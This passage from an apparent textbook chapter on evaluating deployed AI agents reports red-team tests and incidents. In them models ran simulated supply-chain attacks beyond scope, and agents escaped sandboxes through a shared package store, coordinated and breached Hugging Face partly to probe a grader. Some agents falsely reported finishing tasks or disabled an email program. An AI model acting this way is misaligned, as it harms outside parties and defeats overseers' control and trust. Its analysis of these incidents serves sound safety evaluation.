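*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested the model in simulated security exercises. The model had to break into a named machine, and its instructions listed the networks in scope. Most runs began with notes on a long series of failed attempts, and the internet appeared to be reachable. The model could therefore be tempted to try a *supply-chain attack*, which means inserting malicious code into software that the target depends on. Here that software belonged to outside volunteers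 who had no part in the exercise. Other language models simulated every computer, website and person, so the model's actions could not reach a real system.

Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of scenarios. The researchers designed the 100 scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are not estimates of how often it would occur in ordinary use. Some runs reached their limit while the model was still trying to open a fake account, so longer runs might have given higher rates.

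In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often, it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence to its instructions saying that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Much of the original behaviour may therefore have depended on loosely worded limits, which the company running an agent can fix. The four attacks that still occurred are more worrying because the new wording left little room for misunderstanding.

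The scaffold's automatic replies also contributed. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. The scaffold always replied with the same automatic message to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. That reply is a standard setting in a widely used testing scaffold. A scaffold that answered "no", or passed the question to a member of staff, could produce a very different rate.

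Souly and colleagues consider *simulation awareness* the main weakness of their test. Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real and sometimes justified going ahead on the grounds that they weren't. It did so more often than the older models, which may explain part of the increase from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent. But its stated reasons aren't reliable evidence of what caused its actions. In one run it described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it once dismissed a file's fingerprint as fake, saying it had 63 characters when it had 64. It also broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real.

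In OpenAI's own tests, the two models ranked in the opposite order. OpenAI reports that Astra resists prompt injection much better than Sol and is less likely to take unauthorised actions in realistic office settings. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software-security company Socket, says that Astra drew 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks in one OpenAI simulation, compared with 73 for Sol.

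Both results can be correct. Astra may behave better than Sol across a broad range of work but worse in the rare case where every permitted route has failed, so the ranking depends on which situations the testers sample. OpenAI added a similar caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after its release, noting that observing no failures doesn't establish that a system is reliable across settings.

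AISI ran all of these tests without Astra's cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block exactly this kind of activity. The 29.2 per cent figure therefore describes the model in a test scaffold under difficult conditions, not the failure rate of the product as sold. It is a good reason not to rely on the model's own restraint. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but they didn't measure how much. OpenAI says that safeguards for a model at Astra's level must cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people.

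AISI disabled the safeguards again for a capability test published in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company's research network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, and a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is therefore much more informative about what the models can do than about what would happen to a company that monitors its network.

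Tests without safeguards help establish how good the safeguards have to be. Suppose a classifier misses one in ten of the runs that contain a supply-chain attack. In scenarios like AISI's, about 2.9 per cent of all Astra runs would then end in a complete attack, compared with 0.6 per cent of Sol runs, so the same classifier would leave more than four times as much risk with Astra as with Sol.

An evaluator could estimate the real share of misses by running OpenAI's classifiers over the recorded runs, but this wouldn't show what Astra would have done after a classifier stepped in. In the simulation, Astra often kept trying after an obstacle stopped it, so it might also have looked for a way around a block. To find out, evaluators would have to repeat the exercise with the classifiers on.

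## Incidents and observation of agents in live settings

A red team chooses its scenarios in advance, so it mostly finds the kinds of failure that someone thought to look for. People who watch agents at work, or who reconstruct an incident from its logs, can find failures that no test plan covered. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen.

A case is much weaker evidence of how often something happens, because a rate needs a denominator. Suppose the shop receives 40 complaints about refunds in June. That count doesn't give the agent's error rate, partly because customers whom the agent overpaid have little reason to complain, so few of them will. If complaints fall to 20 in July after the shop rewrites the prompt, the new prompt may be the reason, or customers may have bought fewer kettles that month. To find the cause, the shop would need a comparison,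 such as running both prompts side by side.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in. It blamed an autonomous agent system but didn't know which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

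The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, without internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents could still install software from an internal package store they all shared.

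METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that on 8 July an agent whose task seemed impossible noticed traces of other agents in the package store and left a message there asking for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. By OpenAI's account, the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

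OpenAI's assumption about isolation failed because the package store could reach the internet, though the agents couldn't do so directly. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the store and used it to get online. A component test that checked the store for known flaws would have missed them. A review of the whole design could still have found the danger by checking which services an agent can reach and what those services can reach in turn.

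The assumption that agents couldn't communicate failed more simply. In May, during training, agents had begun leaving notes in the store using the ordinary login OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. An integration test with two sandboxes and no language model could have revealed this channel by writing something from one sandbox and looking for it from the other. It would have needed to cover every place where an agent could write, because after OpenAI removed the shared login, the agents found another way to communicate.

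A test of one or two sandboxes would not have shown what more than a thousand agents do with such a channel. Some agents became coordinators, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the group. METR believes the group reached milestones that similar agents working alone would not have reached. Many of the agents were already trying to cheat before they found each other, so this isn't a clean example of individually safe agents becoming unsafe as a group.

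The third assumption was that a grader would read the agents' transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way, which the agents inferred from the benchmark's published paper. OpenAI ran no such check. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce answers that the benchmark accepts, so they could have received full marks by submitting them. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this non-existent grader worked, while OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference matters for prevention because keeping the solutions off the internet would remove the motive in OpenAI's account but not in METR's.

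Impossible tasks added to the pressure. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents allowed to reason for longer also joined the board more often, so the effects of difficulty and persistence are hard to separate. The benchmark's developers had estimated that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the targets could not be attacked through the intended flaw. Someone could have removed many of these impossible tasks by checking the tasks before the run, which is a component test of the benchmark.

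### Alerts without a decision to stop

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools detected parts of this behaviour long before the break-in. The table follows OpenAI's chronology and uses METR's account for when Hugging Face cut off access.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
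| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store and scanned the internal network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login and blocked the flaws it had found |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | OpenAI had restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July |
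| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation and contact Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June is the clearest example. The responders knew that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network, but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't recognise the board's significance in early July. Monitoring had revealed the fault, but OpenAI had no rule for which findings should stop a run.

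OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines the agents' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging the monitor on an incident it already knows about. Someone must also act on an alert, and OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

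OpenAI also reports a preliminary experiment in which running ExploitGym with a product scaffold and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It attributes this result to ChatGPT's scaffold in one passage and to that of Codex, its coding agent, in another, and doesn't give the number of runs. A reduction this large takes many runs to measure. If the original rate were 20 per cent, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.2 per cent, or one run in 500. The result supports testing the product's own configuration, but it is too weak to show that the product would have been safe with a thousand agents sharing a store.

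The incident also gives no usable rate for agents in general. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6 per cent of them. Yet among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. These agents read each other's requests and discoveries, so their choices weren't independent, and the incident is statistically closer to one event than to 700.

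METR's evidence on causes has limits too. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, because there was so much text to read, and they couldn't rule out that its summaries misled them. Their remit didn't include how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's review found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the research model's training runs, and that some training tasks had rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. Testing the model alone on an impossible task with a tempting workaround might have revealed that tendency.

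### When the test set-up is part of the system

Anthropic disclosed similar breaches on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. If the configuration was at fault, checking each test's network boundary before starting the model would probably have been the easiest way to find the error.

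The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. From 25 to 28 July, it ran 122 attempts at hacking exercises with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI noticed these actions because of unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Its technical paper, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), says the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no resulting harm.

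The rate in these runs was 10 in 122, or 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 15 per cent if the runs were independent. This rate combines several models and applies to these exercises with safeguards off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, but without the number of runs for each model, we can't tell which is more prone to such behaviour.

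According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI listed possible causes including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. The effect of adding a sentence about scope in AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra makes this explanation more credible. A simulated internet like the one in those tests might have revealed the July behaviour without exposing anyone to it.

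In all three cases, the test environment was part of the system. OpenAI's agents acted through a package store and in response to a benchmark, and a description of the model would include neither. The environment also lacked safeguards that customers' versions have, so the incidents are better evidence about running such tests than about the products.

The shop could make a similar mistake on a small scale. Suppose it tests 50 refund agents at once, all connected to the same copy of the order database, which has a notes field for each order. If one agent writes "refund approved by staff" on an order, another might read the note and pay the refund. The tester would count two separate results, although one had caused the other. If the test system were still connected to the real email server, customers might also receive messages about refunds that nobody had paid.

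### Two weeks in a live laboratory

Researchers can also set up live conditions. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents their own email accounts, memory files, access to the chat service Discord and almost unrestricted control of a virtual computer. All six ran on the OpenClaw scaffold, four with Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave them ordinary requests and also tried to make them fail.

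The paper describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, damaged their own systems and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the computer's state showed it had not. The paper also describes five attempts that mostly failed, including one in which an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email.

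In one dispute over confidential information, an agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email program and did not reliably check that the information was gone. A component test of the email tool could have passed, since every function it had may have worked. In a system test, a tester could have revealed the fault by asking the agent to delete a message and then inspecting the mailbox. The tester would have had to think of that request first, which is easy with a recorded case to work from. The shop can now test what its agent does when a customer wants an address removed and the agent has no tool for it.

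The agents received messages from owners, other people and other agents, and a displayed name didn't prove who had sent a message. Testing whether an agent obeys strangers therefore requires more than one simulated user, because a test with only one can't show whether the agent confuses one person's authority with another's. For the refund agent, a tester would need at least a customer, someone posing as that customer and a member of staff.

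Shapira and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities, which a single example can be enough to demonstrate, and did not estimate how often failures occur. Twenty experts looking for weaknesses will find more than most users would. But the study provides less evidence about agents left alone for long periods, because people started most of the agents' actions and often had to repair the set-up, and scheduled tasks frequently failed to run. The two models ran on separate Discord servers, and the researchers upgraded OpenClaw partway through, so it is hard to attribute any difference in results to the models themselves.

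### Five months of a deployed interviewer

A company that monitors its agent for months has the added problem that both the agent and its reviewers can change. Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied this in *Reliability of AI Agents* with Zara, an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings, in 14 batches from March to August 2026, on nine aspects such as delays, interruptions and conversation structure.

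Reviewer A scored part of every batch. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and gave interviews from the same batches scores that averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation is the typical spread of the scores.) Zhang and Esposito describe each score as

score = θ(t) + γ(r) + noise,

where θ(t) is the agent's reliability in batch t and γ(r) is the leniency or severity of reviewer r. A batch's average therefore moves when the share of work done by a strict reviewer changes, even if the agent stays the same.

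On 9 May, reviewer A was working alone. In the batch of 10 August, reviewer B scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43 per cent, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 standard deviations. Between those dates, the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the company's raw average rose by 0.13 and so did not show most of the improvement. Over the whole study, the raw trend was almost exactly flat, while the adjusted and smoothed score rose by 0.53.

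Subtracting one number from all of reviewer B's scores wouldn't have worked, because B was much stricter than A about delays, agreed with A about frozen video, and flagged fewer critical failures. The gap also varied somewhat between batches, so the adjustment is approximate. Reviewer A's scores alone show a similar rise, which makes the improvement more credible, although A's standards could have drifted. The practical remedy is to have reviewers overlap in every batch. Companies that use a language model as the judge need the same precaution when they change the model's version.

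The total score also did not reflect a temporary rise in critical failures, mostly cases where sound and picture were out of sync. After a large release on 12 April, the score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the estimated rate of critical failures climbed from 2.8 per cent to a peak of 6.3 per cent in May, then fell to 2.5 per cent by August. A defect in the recording software may have caused some of the apparent failures.

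### Changes outside the release log

The company made three releases that could affect the agent's behaviour, but much of the measured change happened between them. The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the most recent release. Zhang and Esposito offer three possible explanations, which they can't distinguish with their data: someone changed a setting that the release log doesn't cover, the supplier updated the model without changing its name, or different kinds of candidates came for interviews.

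Each explanation calls for a different check. A log of all settings would reveal the first. A weekly component test that replays the same recorded questions to the model could expose a silent update by the supplier. Only monitoring real interviews would reveal a change in the candidates, because a fixed set of test cases would not reflect it. A company that ran a full system test only after each release would have had no reason to test in late May.

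Zhang and Esposito also estimated how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. If the agent's reliability changes randomly with variance q per week, and the last evaluation's estimate had variance P, the forecast's standard deviation after h weeks is √(P + qh). At their estimated rate, this reaches 0.20, the size of the change after the April release, in about five weeks. After that, the company couldn't tell whether a change that large had occurred.

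The 95 per cent interval for this period runs from 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the evidence for unexplained movement in the total score also comes from the single jump in late May. Without that jump, the data are consistent with no movement between releases. The shop shouldn't assume that its own test results stay valid for five weeks, but it could apply the same method to its own scores.

The company also had reviewers test new versions before release. Between May and the end of June, their average overall impression of one test version fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the nine detailed scores barely changed. The problem, which the checklist missed, never reached the live agent. This system test caught it because the form included one open question about the interview as a whole.

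Support tickets provided a check that didn't depend on the reviewers. From May to September, the number of tickets about interviews stayed roughly flat while the number of interviews and the number of tickets about technical problems grew. Relative to technical tickets, interview tickets fell by about 10 per cent a month. This is consistent with the agent improving, though candidates may also have become less inclined to complain. Because the company evaluated the agent throughout, the data can't show whether the evaluations caused any improvement.

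## Trials with the people who use the system

A randomised trial provides the comparison that the study of the job interviewer Zara lacked. It can also include people whom a system test leaves out. A system test of the refund agent covers the product and simulated customers, while a trial can include real customers and the staff who review the larger payments.

Suppose the shop wants to know whether the agent handles refunds better than its staff. It could assign each new request at random to the agent or to staff. Difficult claims and attempted fraud would then be split roughly evenly between the two groups, so if the results differ by more than chance can explain, the agent is the likely cause. The requests that staff answer form the *comparison group*, which shows what would have happened without the agent.

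The shop should also choose its *outcome measure* before the trial starts. The share of customers who receive exactly what the policy allows would be a better measure than customer satisfaction, because overpaid customers tend to be satisfied. The person judging this shouldn't know whether the agent or a person handled the request.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues compared chatbots working alone with people using them, first in a 2025 preprint and then in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). The heise online article *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reported that health authorities were already considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients.

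Adlam's *LLM chatbots look smart in tests* describes a trial that gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios from a set of ten designed by physicians. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they would normally consult. All of them had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, for example stay at home or call an ambulance.

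| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect replies. We can't tell from 30 conversations how much of the 60-point loss each problem caused.

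The participants were acting out scenarios, and the models date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to patients using current products. But a newer model has little room to improve on 94.9 per cent. Most of any further gain in naming conditions would have to come from the conversation, perhaps through questions about symptoms the person left out.

The researchers also concluded that simulated conversations fail to predict the problems that arise with real users. The shop's system test relies on simulated customers, so it may miss these problems. A simulated customer might state the purchase date and the fault in its first message, while a real customer might write only "kettle broken, want my money back".

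### Clinicians with an assistant

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with professional users at 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide most of the care there. AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, read their notes during each consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they were free to ignore.

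The researchers randomised 103 officers, 52 with the tool and 51 without, rather than individual patients, because an officer could apply what they had learned from the tool to the next patient. This design, called *cluster randomisation*, reduces precision because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. With *m* patients per officer and a correlation of ρ between their results, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a factor of 1.5, so their 9,347 patients provided about as much information as 6,200 independent ones.

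The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for clinic and officer, however, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool (95 per cent confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher).

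The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the proportion of patients with the tool varied widely between clinics. One clinic had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without, while another had 90 with it and 585 without. If failure rates differ between clinics, the raw percentages mix the tool's effect with those differences.

The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not demonstrate a benefit, but it does not rule one out. Agweyu and colleagues partly blame an unexpectedly low failure rate, but the control group's rate of 2.0 per cent is exactly what their sample-size calculation assumed. A better explanation is that they planned the trial to detect a halving of failures. By the usual formula, a trial with the same clustering would need about 32,000 patients to have an 80 per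 cent chance of detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent.

The trial also examined some of the steps between the tool's advice and the patient's recovery. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 of them, but officers often didn't follow it.

| What the officer did with the advice | Cases | Cases in which the panel thought this justified |
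|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 |

Some of the tool's good advice was therefore not influencing clinicians' decisions. An earlier study of an almost identical tool in the same network suggests that how a company introduces the tool matters. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, Korom and colleagues (2025) reported 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, and said that these results required actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. The later trial added no incentives to use it. However, the earlier study measured errors, so it doesn't establish that more encouragement would have helped patients recover.

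The trial's evidence for better decisions comes mainly from 2,000 sets of notes. Reviewers rated how appropriate the diagnosis and treatment plan were, and the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care. The trial found no clear difference in antibiotic use for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at two Nigerian clinics whose design could help with the problem of copied suggestions. Health workers drafted a care plan, then could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic assessed both versions without knowing which was which. The study also used laboratory tests.

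Better care might not reduce failures within two weeks. One of the Kenyan trial's researchers points out that many patients in general practice get better by themselves or need little treatment, according to ICT&health's *Generative AI improves decision-making in general practice* (2026). So the trial reveals a weakness in how the advice was used, but it can't establish that this weakness explains the main result.

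### A warning that required no response

A hospital trial at the University of Virginia found no benefit to patients from displaying a model's predictions to staff. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested a predictive model, not a language model, on an 85-bed heart ward. The model used continuous heart and breathing measurements to estimate each patient's risk of suddenly getting worse, and a screen showed how that risk was changing. Staff received training, but the hospital didn't require any particular response.

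The researchers randomly chose which groups of beds the display would cover. Across 10,422 hospital visits, the display made no significant difference to the number of hours patients spent free of events such as cardiac arrest or emergency transfer to intensive care.

The scores did contain some information about patients. Those with a large spike in risk stayed 6.8 days on average, compared with 3.4 days for the others. But longer stays also give a spike more time to occur, and staff may already have known which patients were getting worse. Keim-Malpass and colleagues want future designs to focus on how clinicians interpret such displays, how they communicate and how care is organised. Because the trial tested only a display that didn't require a response, it can't show whether requiring one would have helped, though the lack of a requirement is the obvious possible explanation for the result.

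Clinicians also interfered with the comparison by moving 11 per cent of patients into or out of beds with a display, and sicker patients tended to move towards the displays. The analysis removed patients once they moved. If the sickest patients left the comparison group, that group would look healthier, which could hide a benefit of the display. The moves also suggest that at least some clinicians valued the display.

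Another warning system had much better results. In a trial across 74 hospital units, 0.55 per cent of patients died in hospital with the system and 0.95 per cent without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. The system used nurses' real-time records, while the Virginia system used body measurements. The hospitals and ways of working also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison why it did better.

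### Novices in a laboratory

In biosecurity trials, unlike in most trials, a developer hopes to show that access to a model makes no difference. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomised 153 people with little laboratory experience to eight weeks with either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models had their safety classifiers switched off.

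Four people with language models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group, who had no models (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half, which would mean about 17 successes per 100 people instead of 7.

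Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would require roughly 320 people per group, more than four times as many as took part.

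Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The group with models got further in 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

As in the medical chatbot trial, the models' strong test results didn't lead to equally strong results for their users. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Four in ten users never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The participants had only four hours of training with language models, so more skilled users might have gained more. The researchers warn against treating the result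 as a worst case or as an estimate for models with better tools. The upper bound of 2.62 times is also high for a result used to certify safety.

### Proposals for larger field evaluations

Separate trials are hard to combine because they use different tasks and measures. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which tests the same application at three levels: model testing of what it can do, red-teaming, and field testing with people who use it under ordinary conditions. Using all three could show where a problem first appears.

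NIST piloted the method, and one task was to discuss a television series without revealing the plot of certain episodes. Such a task is safe and easy to repeat, but success at it is weak evidence that an agent pays refunds correctly.

In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME). In its "testing sandbox", thousands of remote participants would use commercial systems to complete realistic tasks and report when they got confused, corrected an answer or gave up. Scripted programs would run the same scenarios, and both people and a language model would score the two sets of results with the same criteria. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into regular indicators, such as how much rework a system causes.

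Pairing people with scripts could reveal the kind of gap that Bean and colleagues found. FRAME still wouldn't involve observing an actual workplace, because participants would do substitute tasks chosen to avoid harm. For example, a panel member who pretends to have a broken kettle doesn't stand to lose €40. The proposal also focuses on describing use, so showing that a system caused an improvement would require adding a group that did the same tasks without it.

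*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) presents a related framework that starts with the concerns of people at one site. The name stands for contextualize, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend. In the paper's classroom example, teachers and school leaders worry that people will defer too much to a chatbot. Evaluators define this concern, choose behaviour that would reveal it, test for that behaviour and analyse the results. They then explain the findings to the school and keep monitoring.

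In the refund agent, the same worry might be that staff approve every claim above €100 without reading it. The shop could put some invalid claims in a test queue and use the share that staff approve as a failure rate for human oversight.

ARIA has completed a pilot. The FRAME and CIRCLE papers describe designs with illustrative examples but report no field results showing whether their methods lead to better decisions. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that many teams may be unable to do this work alone, which is one reason they want organisations to share methods and tools.

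### Speed, updates and other sites

Trials can take years. The Virginia trial was due to start in January 2021, according to its protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (2021), and its results came out in February 2026. But the Kenyan trial enrolled all its patients in twelve weeks, and follow-up, analysis and publication took most of the following year. A company that runs a trial for its own decisions can avoid some of that delay.

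The rarer an outcome is, the longer a trial must run to detect a change in it. The constructed shop handles 10,000 refund requests a month. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in errors from 2 to 3 per cent, it needs about 3,800 requests per group, which takes less than a month. To have the same chance of detecting a doubling in payments to strangers, from one to two in 10,000 requests, it needs about 235,000 requests per group, which takes almost four years. Trials therefore suit common failures, and the shop would have to rely on its guardrail, tests and red-teaming for rare ones.

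Products also change during trials. In Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to whatever three companies offered that summer, and its results can't be separated by model. Agweyu and colleagues tested a particular GPT-4o release and call their result a "temporal benchmark".

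An evaluator can freeze the configuration and get a clear result, but the product it describes may soon disappear. Or the evaluator can randomise access to a service and let it update normally. That result is useful to a buyer but can't be used to certify one fixed configuration. The shop could keep sending a small random share of requests to the old version after each update, but it would have to run two versions and might give some customers worse service.

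Some findings about users may still hold after a new model makes the scores out of date. People will probably still leave out relevant facts, though a model that asks better questions could make this less of a problem. The shop would need to test that with its own customers.

An average effect may also not hold at another site. Penda's clinics are private, urban and regularly audited, so they had less room to improve than clinics with weaker checks. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, one of the trial's researchers said that the findings need evaluation in richer countries, where standards are already high.

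Even within Penda, it is quite uncertain how much the tool's effect varies between clinics. Agweyu and colleagues describe the variation as low, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.22 on the log odds ratio scale. Around their pooled odds ratio of 0.76, that would put most clinics between about 0.5 and 1.2. But the interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.01 to 0.67, and at the upper end the range would be roughly 0.2 to 2.8. The tool could then greatly reduce failures in some clinics and increase them in others. A manager at a clinic outside the trial would need to know what made the tool work where it did. Realist evaluation tries to answer this by examining context and mechanism.

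## Realist evaluation of deployed systems

Programme evaluation is the study of whether organised attempts to change something, such as job training or crime prevention schemes, achieve their aims. Governments and charities use it to decide which programmes to keep, change or copy elsewhere.

Realist evaluation suits programmes that succeed in some places and fail in others. In *Realist Evaluation*, Pawson and Tilley (2004) replace the question "Does it work?" with "What works for whom, in what circumstances, in what respects, and how?"

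A randomised trial compares averages, so it can show that the refund agent improves results without showing how. Realist evaluators use a *generative* account of causation, in which something within the people or things involved produces the result when conditions allow. The UK government's *Supplementary Guide* to the method gives the example of gunpowder, which a spark will set off if the powder is dry and confined. Suppose half the barrels in a store are damp. A trial on a random sample would show that a spark sets off about half of them. That figure is correct for this store, but the owner of another store would need to know that damp powder doesn't ignite.

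Wong, Westhorp and colleagues (2016) explain in *RAMESES II reporting standards for realist evaluations* that realist evaluators compare how a programme works in different places or for different people, whereas a trial compares participants with non-participants.

### Context, mechanism and outcome

For Pawson and Tilley, a *mechanism* is how people interpret and act on what a programme offers. *Context* means the conditions that affect whether the mechanism operates, such as workloads, relationships and incentives. The *outcome pattern* is the full set of intended and unintended results across people and sites. A *context-mechanism-outcome configuration* joins the three in a falsifiable claim that, under particular conditions, people respond in a particular way, which produces a particular result.

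A mechanism is different from a component. Pawson and Tilley use the example of a school breakfast club, which might improve learning by feeding hungry children, by getting them to school on time or by giving parents and teachers a chance to talk. It might also give pupils time to plan mischief. In the refund agent, the screen on which staff review large payments is a component, and it could lead staff to check them carefully or to approve them automatically.

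### One agent, two firms

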